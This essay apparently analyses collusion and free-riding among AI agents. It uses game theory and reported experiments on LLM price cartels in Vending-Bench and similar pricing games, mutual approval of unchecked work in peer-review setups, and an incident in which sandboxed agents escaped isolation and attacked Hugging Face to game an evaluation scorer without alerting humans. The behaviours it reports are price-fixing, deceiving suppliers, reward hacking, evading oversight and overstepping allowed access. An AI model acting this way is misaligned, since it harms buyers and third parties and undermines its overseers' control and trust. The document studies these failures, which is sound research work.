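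If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, because it loses 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus. Its partner, still on 7, then does best by dropping to 5. The same reasoning applies at every level, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2. The result is the same on a scale of 700, where the bonus of 4 is less than 1% of the range. The game is a larger version of CoopEval's traveler's dilemma, where selfish language models also ended up close to the worst outcome.

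Some concern for the partner partly solves the problem. When one agent drops from 7 to 6, it gains 1 and its partner loses 3. An agent that values its partner's payoff at least a third as much as its own has no reason to drop, so both choosing 7 becomes an equilibrium.

But both choosing 0 remains an equilibrium too. An agent that improves its part alone doesn't improve the service, and it loses its bonus of 2 to its partner. Even if the designer removes the bonus and both agents care only about the service's quality, neither can raise that quality by improving its part alone. A fully shared objective makes the best outcome stable but doesn't rule out the worst, so the agents still need a way to move together from the worst to the best.

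### Language models with generous partners

Language models in mixed groups can free-ride more deliberately. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested models in a collective-risk dilemma, in which players pay into a pool over several rounds and risk losing what they have kept if the pool misses its target. Grok 4.20 contributed generously, and most other models contributed less as the number of Grok players in a group rose from one to five. GPT-5.6 Luna held back from the start, even while the pool was below its target, and gave only 10.5 units alongside five Grok players. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also gave less than their fair share, but mainly because they stopped once the pool had reached the target, when further payments would have been wasted. Qwen3-235B did not reduce its contributions in this way.

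A group could miss its target because players withheld small amounts. If Qwen3-235B had contributed 2 units in the last round wherever it contributed nothing, 92% of the 323 failed mixed groups that included it would have reached the target, assuming the other players' moves stayed the same. In most games, though, one Grok player was enough for a group with five Qwen players to succeed. Generous agents can therefore help a group reach its target while making it easier for others to contribute less.

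Low output per agent doesn't prove free-riding. People often produce less per head as their group grows, a pattern known as the Ringelmann effect. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found a much steeper decline in debates between language models. By its formula, eight models are worth at most about 1.3 fully efficient models, while eight people are worth roughly 2.8 to 6.5 fully efficient people. The paper doesn't attribute this decline to loafing. The models' answers had correlations of 0.56 to 0.85, so an extra model added little regardless of effort.

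## Do agents need a shared objective to collude against outsiders?

Supporters of independence worry that a shared objective would stop sellers from undercutting a cartel, but this matters much less if sellers that care only about their own profit fix prices anyway. Markets are a good place to test whether they do, because researchers can measure outsiders' losses in money.

### Programs that learned to charge more

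Some of the first evidence came from programs far simpler than language models. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of programs sell competing products in a simulated market. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. It used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value for every price in every situation. With 225 possible situations and 15 prices, the table had 3,375 entries. The program usually charged the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tried one at random. After each period, it moved the entry it had just used towards

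profit this period + δ × the best estimate for the next situation

where δ (delta) is how much a unit of profit next period is worth now. The rival's profit doesn't appear in the formula.

The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude. They still earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over competition. (For the two sellers who earn 16 each when competing and 18 as a cartel, that is 17.4 to 17.8.) When one program was forced to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both returned to roughly their old prices over the next several periods. The cut was unprofitable, so each program had a reason to keep its price high.

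One objection is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and a real seller would lose a lot of money on random prices long before then. The outcome also depends on how the programs learn. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) found that prices ended up much closer to the competitive level when programs also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged. Some of the high prices in such simulations may therefore come from poor learning rather than a threat of retaliation.

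*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. The researchers had to use changes in pricing patterns to infer who had adopted it, so the study provides little evidence about how the software kept prices up.

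The objection about speed largely doesn't apply to language models, because their training data already includes text about price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods, with instructions to each copy to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. The copies could see past prices but couldn't exchange messages, and they settled on prices above the competitive level. Adding a reminder to the prompt that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level.

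These sellers were copies of one model in a very simple market, and a result this sensitive to one sentence may not hold elsewhere. Collusion can also show up in ways other than high prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin, Ojha and colleagues let language models sell several products, and the models divided the products between them instead of competing on each one.

### Anthropic's pricing game

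More recent agents can reach an explicit agreement within minutes of meeting. In experiments Anthropic described in August 2026, three to eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers set prices and buyers favour the cheapest. All paid the same wholesale prices, and each aimed to maximise its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one of them pointed out that everyone's wholesale price was 10 and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches, much like the models that divided up products. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic ran the game without a direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

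An agent doesn't have to care about its rivals to go along with this. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per unit, and buyers take 30 units a round from whoever is cheapest, at any price up to 16. (Only the 10 comes from the experiment.) If all three charge 16, each sells 10 units and earns 60. A seller that drops to 15.99 sells all 30 units and earns about 180, but if the others then sell at cost forever, it earns nothing afterwards. Undercutting therefore gains about 120 once and loses 60 in every later round. It is a bad idea for a seller that expects more than two further rounds. With n sellers, the number is n − 1 further rounds, so the cartel can hold if the chance of another round is at least

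1 − 1/n

This is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight. The buyers pay 180 more per round than they would at a price of 10.

A public listings board can replace the private channel, because a discount that every rival sees and matches straight away wins almost no customers.

However, matching prices don't prove collusion, because sellers in fierce competition would also charge identical prices, close to the wholesale price. Judging the agents' prices requires knowing how far above wholesale they stayed, but Anthropic doesn't give the prices or a competitive baseline. It also doesn't say which models played or how many games it ran. The private messages are stronger evidence, since the agents put their agreement in writing.

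Anthropic presents both results as failures caused by conformity and suggests that competition can disappear when agents all act alike. If conformity were the only cause, sellers running on different models should collude much less. The calculation above instead relies on the fear of a price war, which applies to any sellers that look far enough ahead.

### Vending machines at the same location

Vending-Bench, a series of tests by the company Andon Labs, has put models from different developers into one market. The original *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested whether a single agent could run a simulated vending machine business. Even the best models had runs in which they forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and they rarely recovered. *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent a simulated year and scores it on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at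 the same location and can email and trade with one another.

Each agent in the Arena has an individual objective. *Andon Labs*, a page in an unofficial digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a prompt that tells agents they are competing and threatens the less profitable ones with shutdown. If agents cared only about their rank, two sellers would have nothing to gain from a cartel, because one of them must still come last. With three sellers, two could gain at the expense of the third. A seller could also improve its rank by proposing a price floor and then breaking it.

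Claude Opus 4.6 nevertheless formed a cartel in the Arena, fixing prices and deceiving other players. It had done well on its own, finishing the year with an average of just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism. Andon Labs called it "highly motivated to win" and more prone to concerning actions than earlier models, Inc. reported.

Andon Labs followed up with three posts, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The table covers games from the last two, in which every model's goal was again to make as much money as possible for itself.

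| Model | Arena games | What it did about collusion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5, with the next two models | Never accepted an invitation |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same 5 | Accepted invitations but proposed none |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same 5 | Proposed every cartel that formed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 | Proposed or joined a cartel in every game |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4, with the next two models | Rejected the idea about thirty times |
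| GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | The same 4 | Did not collude |

Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs also compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Even after Andon Labs adjusted for this, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

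Ignorance of the law doesn't explain the cartels. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price-fixing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 likewise recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

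This evidence is limited because the models knew they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were part of the simulation, and Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed price coordination. An agent that knew it had real customers couldn't use either argument. But agents don't always know whether their customers are real, and a model that looks for excuses to collude might find others in a real market.

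### A price floor that lasted until the others agreed

In July 2026, Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. In one episode, which Reece (2026) quotes from TechCrunch, all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin is a very good trade for an agent that wants the highest balance. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so Sol could hope to sell up to three times as many bottles. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the same account. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it. When Opus then matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to the simulation's "management" and demanded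 that it penalize Opus. Management answered every complaint by saying that it might or might not act, and it never did.

Supporters of independence count on sellers to break cartels like this, and Sol did so at the first opportunity. Yet customers gained almost nothing, because two of the machines were now selling a $1.50 drink for $2.14 instead of $2.15. Part of the 64-cent markup has to cover the machine's fees, so it isn't all cartel profit, but a one-cent price cut is weak protection for buyers.

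Opus 5 took part in a cartel in every game, but it also broke the most truces. TechRepublic reports that it broke 11 across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Joining a cartel and breaking a truce could both raise its own balance. The three models came from different companies, so similarity between copies is unlikely to be the whole explanation for collusion.

### Removing the training that Anthropic blamed

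Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published with the model in May, gives a partial account of where this behaviour came from. Some of Opus 4.7's training focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. The explanation doesn't mention cartels by name, although Andon Labs had reported price-fixing among Opus 4.7's behaviours.

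The new model was much worse at business. On Vending-Bench 2, where each agent runs its machine alone, these were the final balances at two settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic attributes the decline to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and less able to negotiate good deals. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Andon Labs also suspects that the longer reasoning at the maximum setting filled the model's memory and made it forget things, so the removed training probably accounts for only part of the decline.

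It is less clear whether the cartels stopped. Anthropic's system card reports that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the kind of concerning behaviour seen in other recent models, and Anderson writes that the behaviours "disappeared" once Anthropic removed the training. But Andon Labs' post, published the same day as the system card, reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices and divided up markets, though less often than earlier models. It no longer lied about refunds or used supplies to control a competitor's prices.

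In one case, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that coordinating prices was a business strategy, and accepted the deal. It raised the prices of its core drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened other agents with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. In theory, the same threat sustains a cartel among selfish sellers. When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, it tended to cite the risk of punishment. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instead written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains from collusion.

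The training that Anthropic describes taught a model to make money and resist exploitation, but none of it gave agents a shared objective. The model that went without this training colluded less, which counts against the idea that collusion is mainly a side effect of teaching agents to care about each other. However, the comparison isn't controlled, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may differ in other ways. Cartels also became more common again with Fable 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic wrote in May that it was working on new training to restore business skills while keeping behaviour ethical, but it is unclear from the later results alone whether that training caused the increase.

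Opus 5 also shows that a general safety test can easily miss collusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls the model the company's most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit, and has no section on Vending-Bench. The audit covers many kinds of behaviour, so a model can score well on it overall and still collude on Vending-Bench.

The September games with Opus 5.5 are more encouraging. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four without colluding and finished with an average of $10,530, so a model can evidently do well in the Arena without a cartel. But those games can't show how a model that refuses to collude would fare against two rivals that do. Opus 5.5 also wasn't always honest, even though it refused to collude. In one solo run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices.

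### Would a shared objective make it worse?

Giving agents individual objectives does not by itself prevent collusion. Selfish agents have colluded with and without a way to talk, even in markets where they had strong reasons to betray one another. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 stayed out of the cartels although they had the same incentive as the others. Something about those models kept them out, because the objective alone would not have.

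In theory, a shared objective should add to the danger of collusion, because sellers that care only about their joint profit have no reason to undercut each other, even in a final round or with a discount that their rivals couldn't see. It should therefore make the most difference where selfish sellers would struggle to sustain a cartel. When there are only a few sellers with a private channel, selfish agents may already charge close to the cartel price, leaving little for a shared objective to add.

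Anthropic's pricing game, the Vending-Bench Arena and the studies by Calvano and Fish can't measure the difference a shared objective makes, because every seller in them pursued its own profit. Piche and colleagues trained copies of the same model on individual and team rewards, but nobody outside the pair could lose anything in their coin game.

A direct test would keep the market, the models, the channels and the number of rounds the same and change only the sellers' instructions. Some groups would maximise their own profits, some the sellers' joint profit, and some the combined gain of sellers and buyers. The test would measure how far prices rose from the competitive level towards the cartel level, and how much buyers lost as a result. It should include a final round that the sellers know about and discounts that rivals can't observe. If selfish sellers still keep prices as high as sellers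 maximising joint profit under these conditions, the shared objective adds little. If only the selfish sellers start undercutting, the shared objective makes collusion worse.

The market in such a test must also allow buyers to buy less when the price rises. In the three-seller example, buyers take 30 units at any price up to 16, so raising the price from 10 to 16 moves 180 from buyers to sellers and leaves their combined gain unchanged. Sellers that maximise that combined gain would have no reason to prefer the lower price. They would prefer it only if some buyers bought less as the price rose, or if the objective gave extra weight to buyers.

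Researchers could test whether training for teamwork leaves a lasting habit, which changing the instructions wouldn't reveal, by training some copies of a model on team rewards and others on individual rewards, using tasks unrelated to markets. They would then tell all the copies to maximise their own profit as rival sellers. Anderson expects fully cooperative training to make large-scale collusion more likely if it teaches agents to defer to a group. He expects competitive training to encourage exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents, but he doesn't test either prediction. The experiment would also need a third set of copies with no extra training, because if Anthropic is right about Opus 4.7, training on individual rewards could raise the rate of collusion too.

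## When agents approve each other's unchecked work

The vending machine cartels took money from customers. Agents that review one another's work can also collude against their own principal, simply by approving everything. Each agent free-rides by skipping its share of the checking, and each benefits when its own work gets through. Agents already do a lot of this reviewing. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. Only 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. (A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.)

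### When skipping the review pays

Suppose two agents each write half of a program and review the other's half. The principal pays each agent 10. Reviewing costs the reviewer 1 and always catches an error, which the author then fixes for free. Each half has a 10% chance of containing an error. If an error gets through and the principal later traces it, both agents lose 20, because they delivered the program together.

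If the principal traces 10% of these errors, an unreviewed half lowers each agent's expected payoff by 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.2. The table shows each agent's expected payoff at this tracing rate and two higher ones.

| Chance of tracing an error | Both review | Only one reviews | Neither reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 each | 8.8 for the reviewer, 9.8 for the other | 9.6 each |
| 40% | 9 each | 8.2 for the reviewer, 9.2 for the other | 8.4 each |
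| 60% | 9 each | 7.8 for the reviewer, 8.8 for the other | 7.6 each |

When the chance is 10%, each agent does better by approving the other's half unread, whatever the other does. Mutual approval is therefore the only equilibrium, and both agents prefer it to mutual review. At 40%, each agent still does better by approving unread, but both would be better off if both reviewed, so this is an ordinary social dilemma. At 60%, even a selfish agent reviews.

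Selfish agents start reviewing at a 50% error rate. Agents that maximise the pair's total payoff start at 25%, because each also counts the other's loss from an error. A shared objective therefore ends the free-riding between 25% and 50%, but makes no difference below 25%, where the two agents gain while their principal loses. If the principal loses 30 from each error, mutual approval at the 10% rate gives the agents an extra 0.6 each and loses the principal 6. An agent whose objective included the principal's loss would review in every row.

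This kind of collusion is also easier to sustain than a price cartel, because neither agent is tempted to break ranks the way a seller is tempted to undercut. When errors are seldom traced, an agent gains nothing by being the only one to review. The two agents don't need to make threats, meet again or exchange messages.

A bounty for each error found can make reviewing worthwhile, but it has to rise as errors become rarer. At the 10% tracing rate, a bounty of 8 is enough. If the authors improve until only 1% of halves contain an error, it has to be 98. In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove a related result for blockchains, where users must verify records without a central authority. No system of rewards makes it an equilibrium for authors and reviewers to be honest every time if reviewing costs anything, honest work always passes, and reviewers can only report success or failure.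 When nobody cheats, reviewers have nothing to find, so they stop checking, and authors can then gain by cheating.

Planted errors avoid this problem. If the principal secretly puts an error of its own in one of every ten halves and fines a reviewer 20 for passing it, approving a half without reading it costs the reviewer 2 on average, while reviewing it costs 1. This works no matter how good the authors are.

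Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with each other is much less reliable than checking some of their reviews against trusted ones. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) uses the example of students who grade each other's essays. The students can agree without reading carefully, for instance by all grading on length. Comparing some grades with a teaching assistant's, and giving a fixed reward for the rest, gave stronger guarantees than a large class of schemes that reward agreement, and needed fewer trusted grades.

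Hiring someone to check the reviewers may not solve the problem, since the checker may need checking too. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) considers a chain in which each monitor investigates the one before and can take a payment to stay quiet. If the monitors have no ethical motives and investigations sometimes fail, truthful, collusion-free monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit. Otherwise, the chain works only if some monitors care about doing the job properly, which is a reason not to rely on rules alone.

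### A rule that nobody could follow

In *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) had pairs of language models judge each other's work over many episodes. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) uses their setting to study what happens to collusion after it forms.

In Cahyono's version, two agents called Alice and Bob each test a Python function against its specification and record whether it has a bug. Each then sends two messages about the evidence to the other, of up to 200 characters each, and accepts or rejects the other's answer. Each agent must base this decision on the complete, unsummarised log of the other's tool calls. These logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, so they never fit in the messages, and the only way to obey the rule is to reject every time.

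The reward favours accepting a partner's answer. An agent gets 10 points if its verdict on that answer is correct, and another 10 if its partner correctly judges the agent's answer. If the partner is right 90% of the time, an agent's verdicts earn it an average of 9 points if it always accepts and 1 if it always rejects. New agents start by rejecting. After each episode they receive a review, which marks a rejection as wrong whenever the work was sound, and they write a private reflection on it. They remember all of this in later episodes.

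Cahyono calls an episode collusive when both agents accept. By Cahyono's account, Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. Sometimes the agents agreed to it openly, and sometimes one of them privately relaxed the rule. In one of Cahyono's runs, a Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable".

Unlike the payoff table, the game rewards correct verdicts rather than delivery of a joint product, and agents can't obey the rule however much effort they make. High acceptance rates in the game therefore don't show that agents would skip a check they could carry out.

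### Trying to stop it

Cahyono tested three models and saved 15 histories for each, at the point where both agents had accepted each other's work for the second time. Cahyono then resumed each history several times, making a different change each time. The comparisons are fairly clean because each change started from the same histories. The table shows how often both agents accepted each other's work afterwards.

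| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| New partner, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
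| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion, though not to continue it. The task also mattered. In a small test where GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of testing code, a notice that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 episode in 25.

The penalty's failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty only cancelled the 10 points for a correct acceptance. An agent that was sure of its partner's work had almost nothing to gain by rejecting it. The audit message, which told agents that they had broken the rule, had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna but a much smaller one on the other two models.

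After the reward had stopped, replacing one agent ended mutual acceptance, but only because the newcomer always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that it had a new partner made no difference.

While the reward continued, newcomers learned to accept. Within five episodes, collusion had formed again in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 with Gemini, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs always colluded again, even when both were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model. Cahyono contrasts this with Q-learning pricing programs, whose collusion is fragile when they meet a new rival because each has learned to play against a particular partner.

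Wiping both agents' memory ended collusion in every history, but deleting only one part of it usually didn't. Cahyono separately removed the agents' messages, their private reflections and the reasons for their verdicts. Of the nine combinations of model and missing memory, only GPT-6-Luna without its messages stopped colluding. In another test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that could remember only their last five episodes gradually stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. The agents' memories of the rewarded period seem to have mattered more than the habit of accepting each other's work.

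The most successful change was to remove the channel's character limit. Cahyono told the agents about the change and made Bob's work faulty. Alice, who had been accepting summaries, now read the full logs. She accepted faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted no faulty work.

### Collusion or a badly designed task?

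These agents may have been doing the best they could under a bad rule. Obeying it meant rejecting sound work indefinitely, and those rejections were repeatedly marked wrong in review. Accepting the work was collusion only if it went against their principal's interests, which is unclear because the rule required full logs while the agents were rewarded for correct verdicts. Cahyono partly agrees, calling the initial acceptance "a reasonable adaptation to a rule that cannot be followed", but sees its persistence as the problem.

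The repaired-channel result is good evidence for this reading, because agents that had become loyal to their partners or had stopped caring about errors should have let some of the faulty work through. Some smaller tests with GPT-6-Luna also support it. An auditor asked colluding agents whether the full log had arrived, and their partner would lose 10 points if they truthfully said no. None of their 60 answers was a lie. When Bob admitted that his answer might be wrong and asked Alice to accept it anyway, she accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

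The agents' continued collusion after the reward stopped is harder to excuse, because they then lost nothing by rejecting, and new agents in the same position always rejected. One DeepSeek agent reasoned, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept," although the protocol required it to reject. Still, the agents had spent several episodes learning that rejections were wrong, and ending the reward didn't correct that lesson. Deleting the reasons given with past verdicts reduced GPT-6-Luna's collusion to 26%, which fits this explanation. The same deletion changed almost nothing for DeepSeek and Gemini, so their collusion may have been closer to a habit.

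Neither agent could give the verdict "this rule is impossible". *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the models could pass only by cheating. When they could stop and flag the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, though the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Adding a similar option to Cahyono's game would help separate the two readings. Agents that used it would seem to have been stuck with a bad procedure, while agents that kept accepting work would be much harder to defend.

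Agents can also fail to check each other's work without any deal between them. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied over 2,500 runs in which agents worked for separate principals, sometimes with opposed interests. They found no case of an agent choosing on its own to check another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents did so only when the protocol forced them to. The researchers relied partly on automated tagging, so they may have missed some exceptions, but agents could evidently approve each other's work without ever considering a check.

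Repairing the channel also meant that checking took almost no effort, because the full log now arrived and Alice only had to read it. The repair therefore doesn't show whether agents would give up points to check, which is the choice in the payoff table. Cahyono came closest to testing this in another small GPT-6-Luna test, where agents could bid up to 30 points for their partner's log. If the partner is right 90% of the time, the log is worth 9 points to an agent that obeys the rule, since without the log it must reject and will usually be wrong. The log is worth only 1 point to an agent willing to accept without it. New agents bid 10.8 on average and never bid zero. Colluding agents bid 7.2 on average, with 17 of their 60 bids at zero, but agents that had played for rewards and not yet colluded bid about the same, averaging 6.8.

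## Does training for teamwork turn agents against the people they serve?

Cahyono's agents came to accept unchecked work because the reward in their game favoured it. Developers also reward cooperation deliberately. In a technical report from August 2026, OpenAI describes training its frontier models to split a task among subagents and exchange messages with them through a collaboration tool. In that setting, an agent rarely makes a mistake by doing what another agent asks, because both are working on the same task for the same user.

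What a model learns from this training is less certain. It could learn to follow instructions from its team, or from any agent it meets. Both rules produce the same behaviour in training, so they earn the same reward. They differ only when the agent meets others that don't work for its principal, or that have stopped doing what their own principals want. An agent that had learned the broader rule would help these agents too.

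### What different kinds of training reward

Suppose one agent can, with no effort, give another a hint that raises the other's output by 1 unit. If training rewards the pair's total output, giving the hint raises the helper's reward by 1. If training rewards each agent for how far its own output exceeds the other's, giving the hint lowers the helper's reward by 1. Agents trained on the total therefore have a reason to look for others to help, while agents trained to outdo each other have a reason to keep what they know to themselves.

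Anderson's warnings about rewarding individual credit and about competitive training are part of a wider comparison of three kinds of training, each with its own problems.

| Training | What earns reward | What it may encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative | The team's result | Deferring to a group; terse messages that people struggle to read |
| Relative performance | Seeming to contribute more than teammates | Free-riding, false claims of credit, hiding one's work |
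| Competitive | Doing better than rivals | Exploiting others, seeking power over them, resisting correction |

The last entry suggests that competition may not keep agents loyal to their principals, because an agent that learns to ignore rivals' attempts to divert it may also become harder for its own principal to redirect. Anderson doubts that adding a model to grade the agents' conduct would solve any of these problems, because agents that are still rewarded more for misbehaving would learn to do it more subtly. These predictions are untested, although Anthropic's explanation of Opus 4.7's misconduct fits the prediction about exploitation.

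### An attack that nobody ordered

The most detailed evidence on how agents treat a group of strangers comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

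These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Stuck agents wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway, and they hoped to learn more about the scorer from data held at Hugging Face.

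Most of them had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They believed the scorer would check how they got it and fail them, but OpenAI's version didn't check. They could have submitted the answer days earlier and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wrote in a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, that agents in recent incidents had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". Nobody had specified the attack, but its aim, a passing score, came from the evaluation. OpenAI had given each agent its own task and had not told them to serve a group, so any loyalty they showed to each other did not come from their instructions.

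They also knew they were doing something wrong. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." The agents could also restrain each other. One asked its peers, rather than a person, whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

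### The agents that gave up their runs

Information about the scorer was a public good, since every agent could use what any of them posted. An agent could have free-ridden by working only on its own task while urging others to do the research that everybody needed. Wijk and colleagues looked for this behavior and didn't notice it, although agents preferred work that would also help with their own task.

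Some contributions were experiments that could end an agent's run and leave it unable to complete its task. An agent called 53927 had little of its computing budget left when another agent urged it to try one. It agreed, announced what it was about to do and never reported back. Its transcript ends right after the experiment. The others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the attempt.

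KAM1196A was more reluctant. It promised to run a risky experiment, reasoning, "We should obey collective," but later tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it to honour the commitment, arguing that it had already spoiled its own chance of passing and that the information would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A noted a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided that "continuity and fairness says go". It appears to have gone ahead.

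An agent whose name began with EARLY still had a very large budget. It worried that ending its run would forfeit its chance, but others told it to make the sacrifice immediately. It eventually agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Agent 49903 made the opposite choice. It had devised a way for agents to send the others information about the scorer as they finished their tasks, and several agents tried it. When its own turn came, it prepared a more ambitious version, then estimated that this version had a more than 10%, perhaps more than 20%, chance of spoiling its result. The new version would help only if its existing answer was wrong, which it considered less than 5% likely. It withdrew its contribution minutes before submitting.

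A small calculation helps to compare these agents. Let p be an agent's chance of passing if it protects its run. Suppose that giving up the run would raise the chance of passing by b for each of N other agents. An agent that values a pass for someone else at w times a pass for itself should give up its run when

w × N × b ≥ p

Suppose, for illustration, that the sacrifice would raise 300 others' chances of passing by one percentage point each, producing three extra passes on average. An agent with a 50% chance of passing should then make the sacrifice if w is at least 0.17. If its chance is only 2%, a w of 0.007 is enough.

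So a sacrifice by an agent with almost no chance of passing is weak evidence of strong concern for the group. Such agents were the most likely to be asked, because the recruiters appointed by a coordinating agent looked for others with little budget left. Recruiters also sometimes argued that a particular agent had already disqualified itself. By contrast, 49903 was more than 90% confident in its answer and had a lot to lose. Its choice is what we would expect if the agents had a low w, but 49903 is only one of 1,200 agents, and EARLY gave up a large budget.

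Even so, most of these agents did not behave as a completely selfish agent would. An agent with a w of 0 would have no reason to give up even a 2% chance, or to spend effort on information that would arrive only after its own run had ended.

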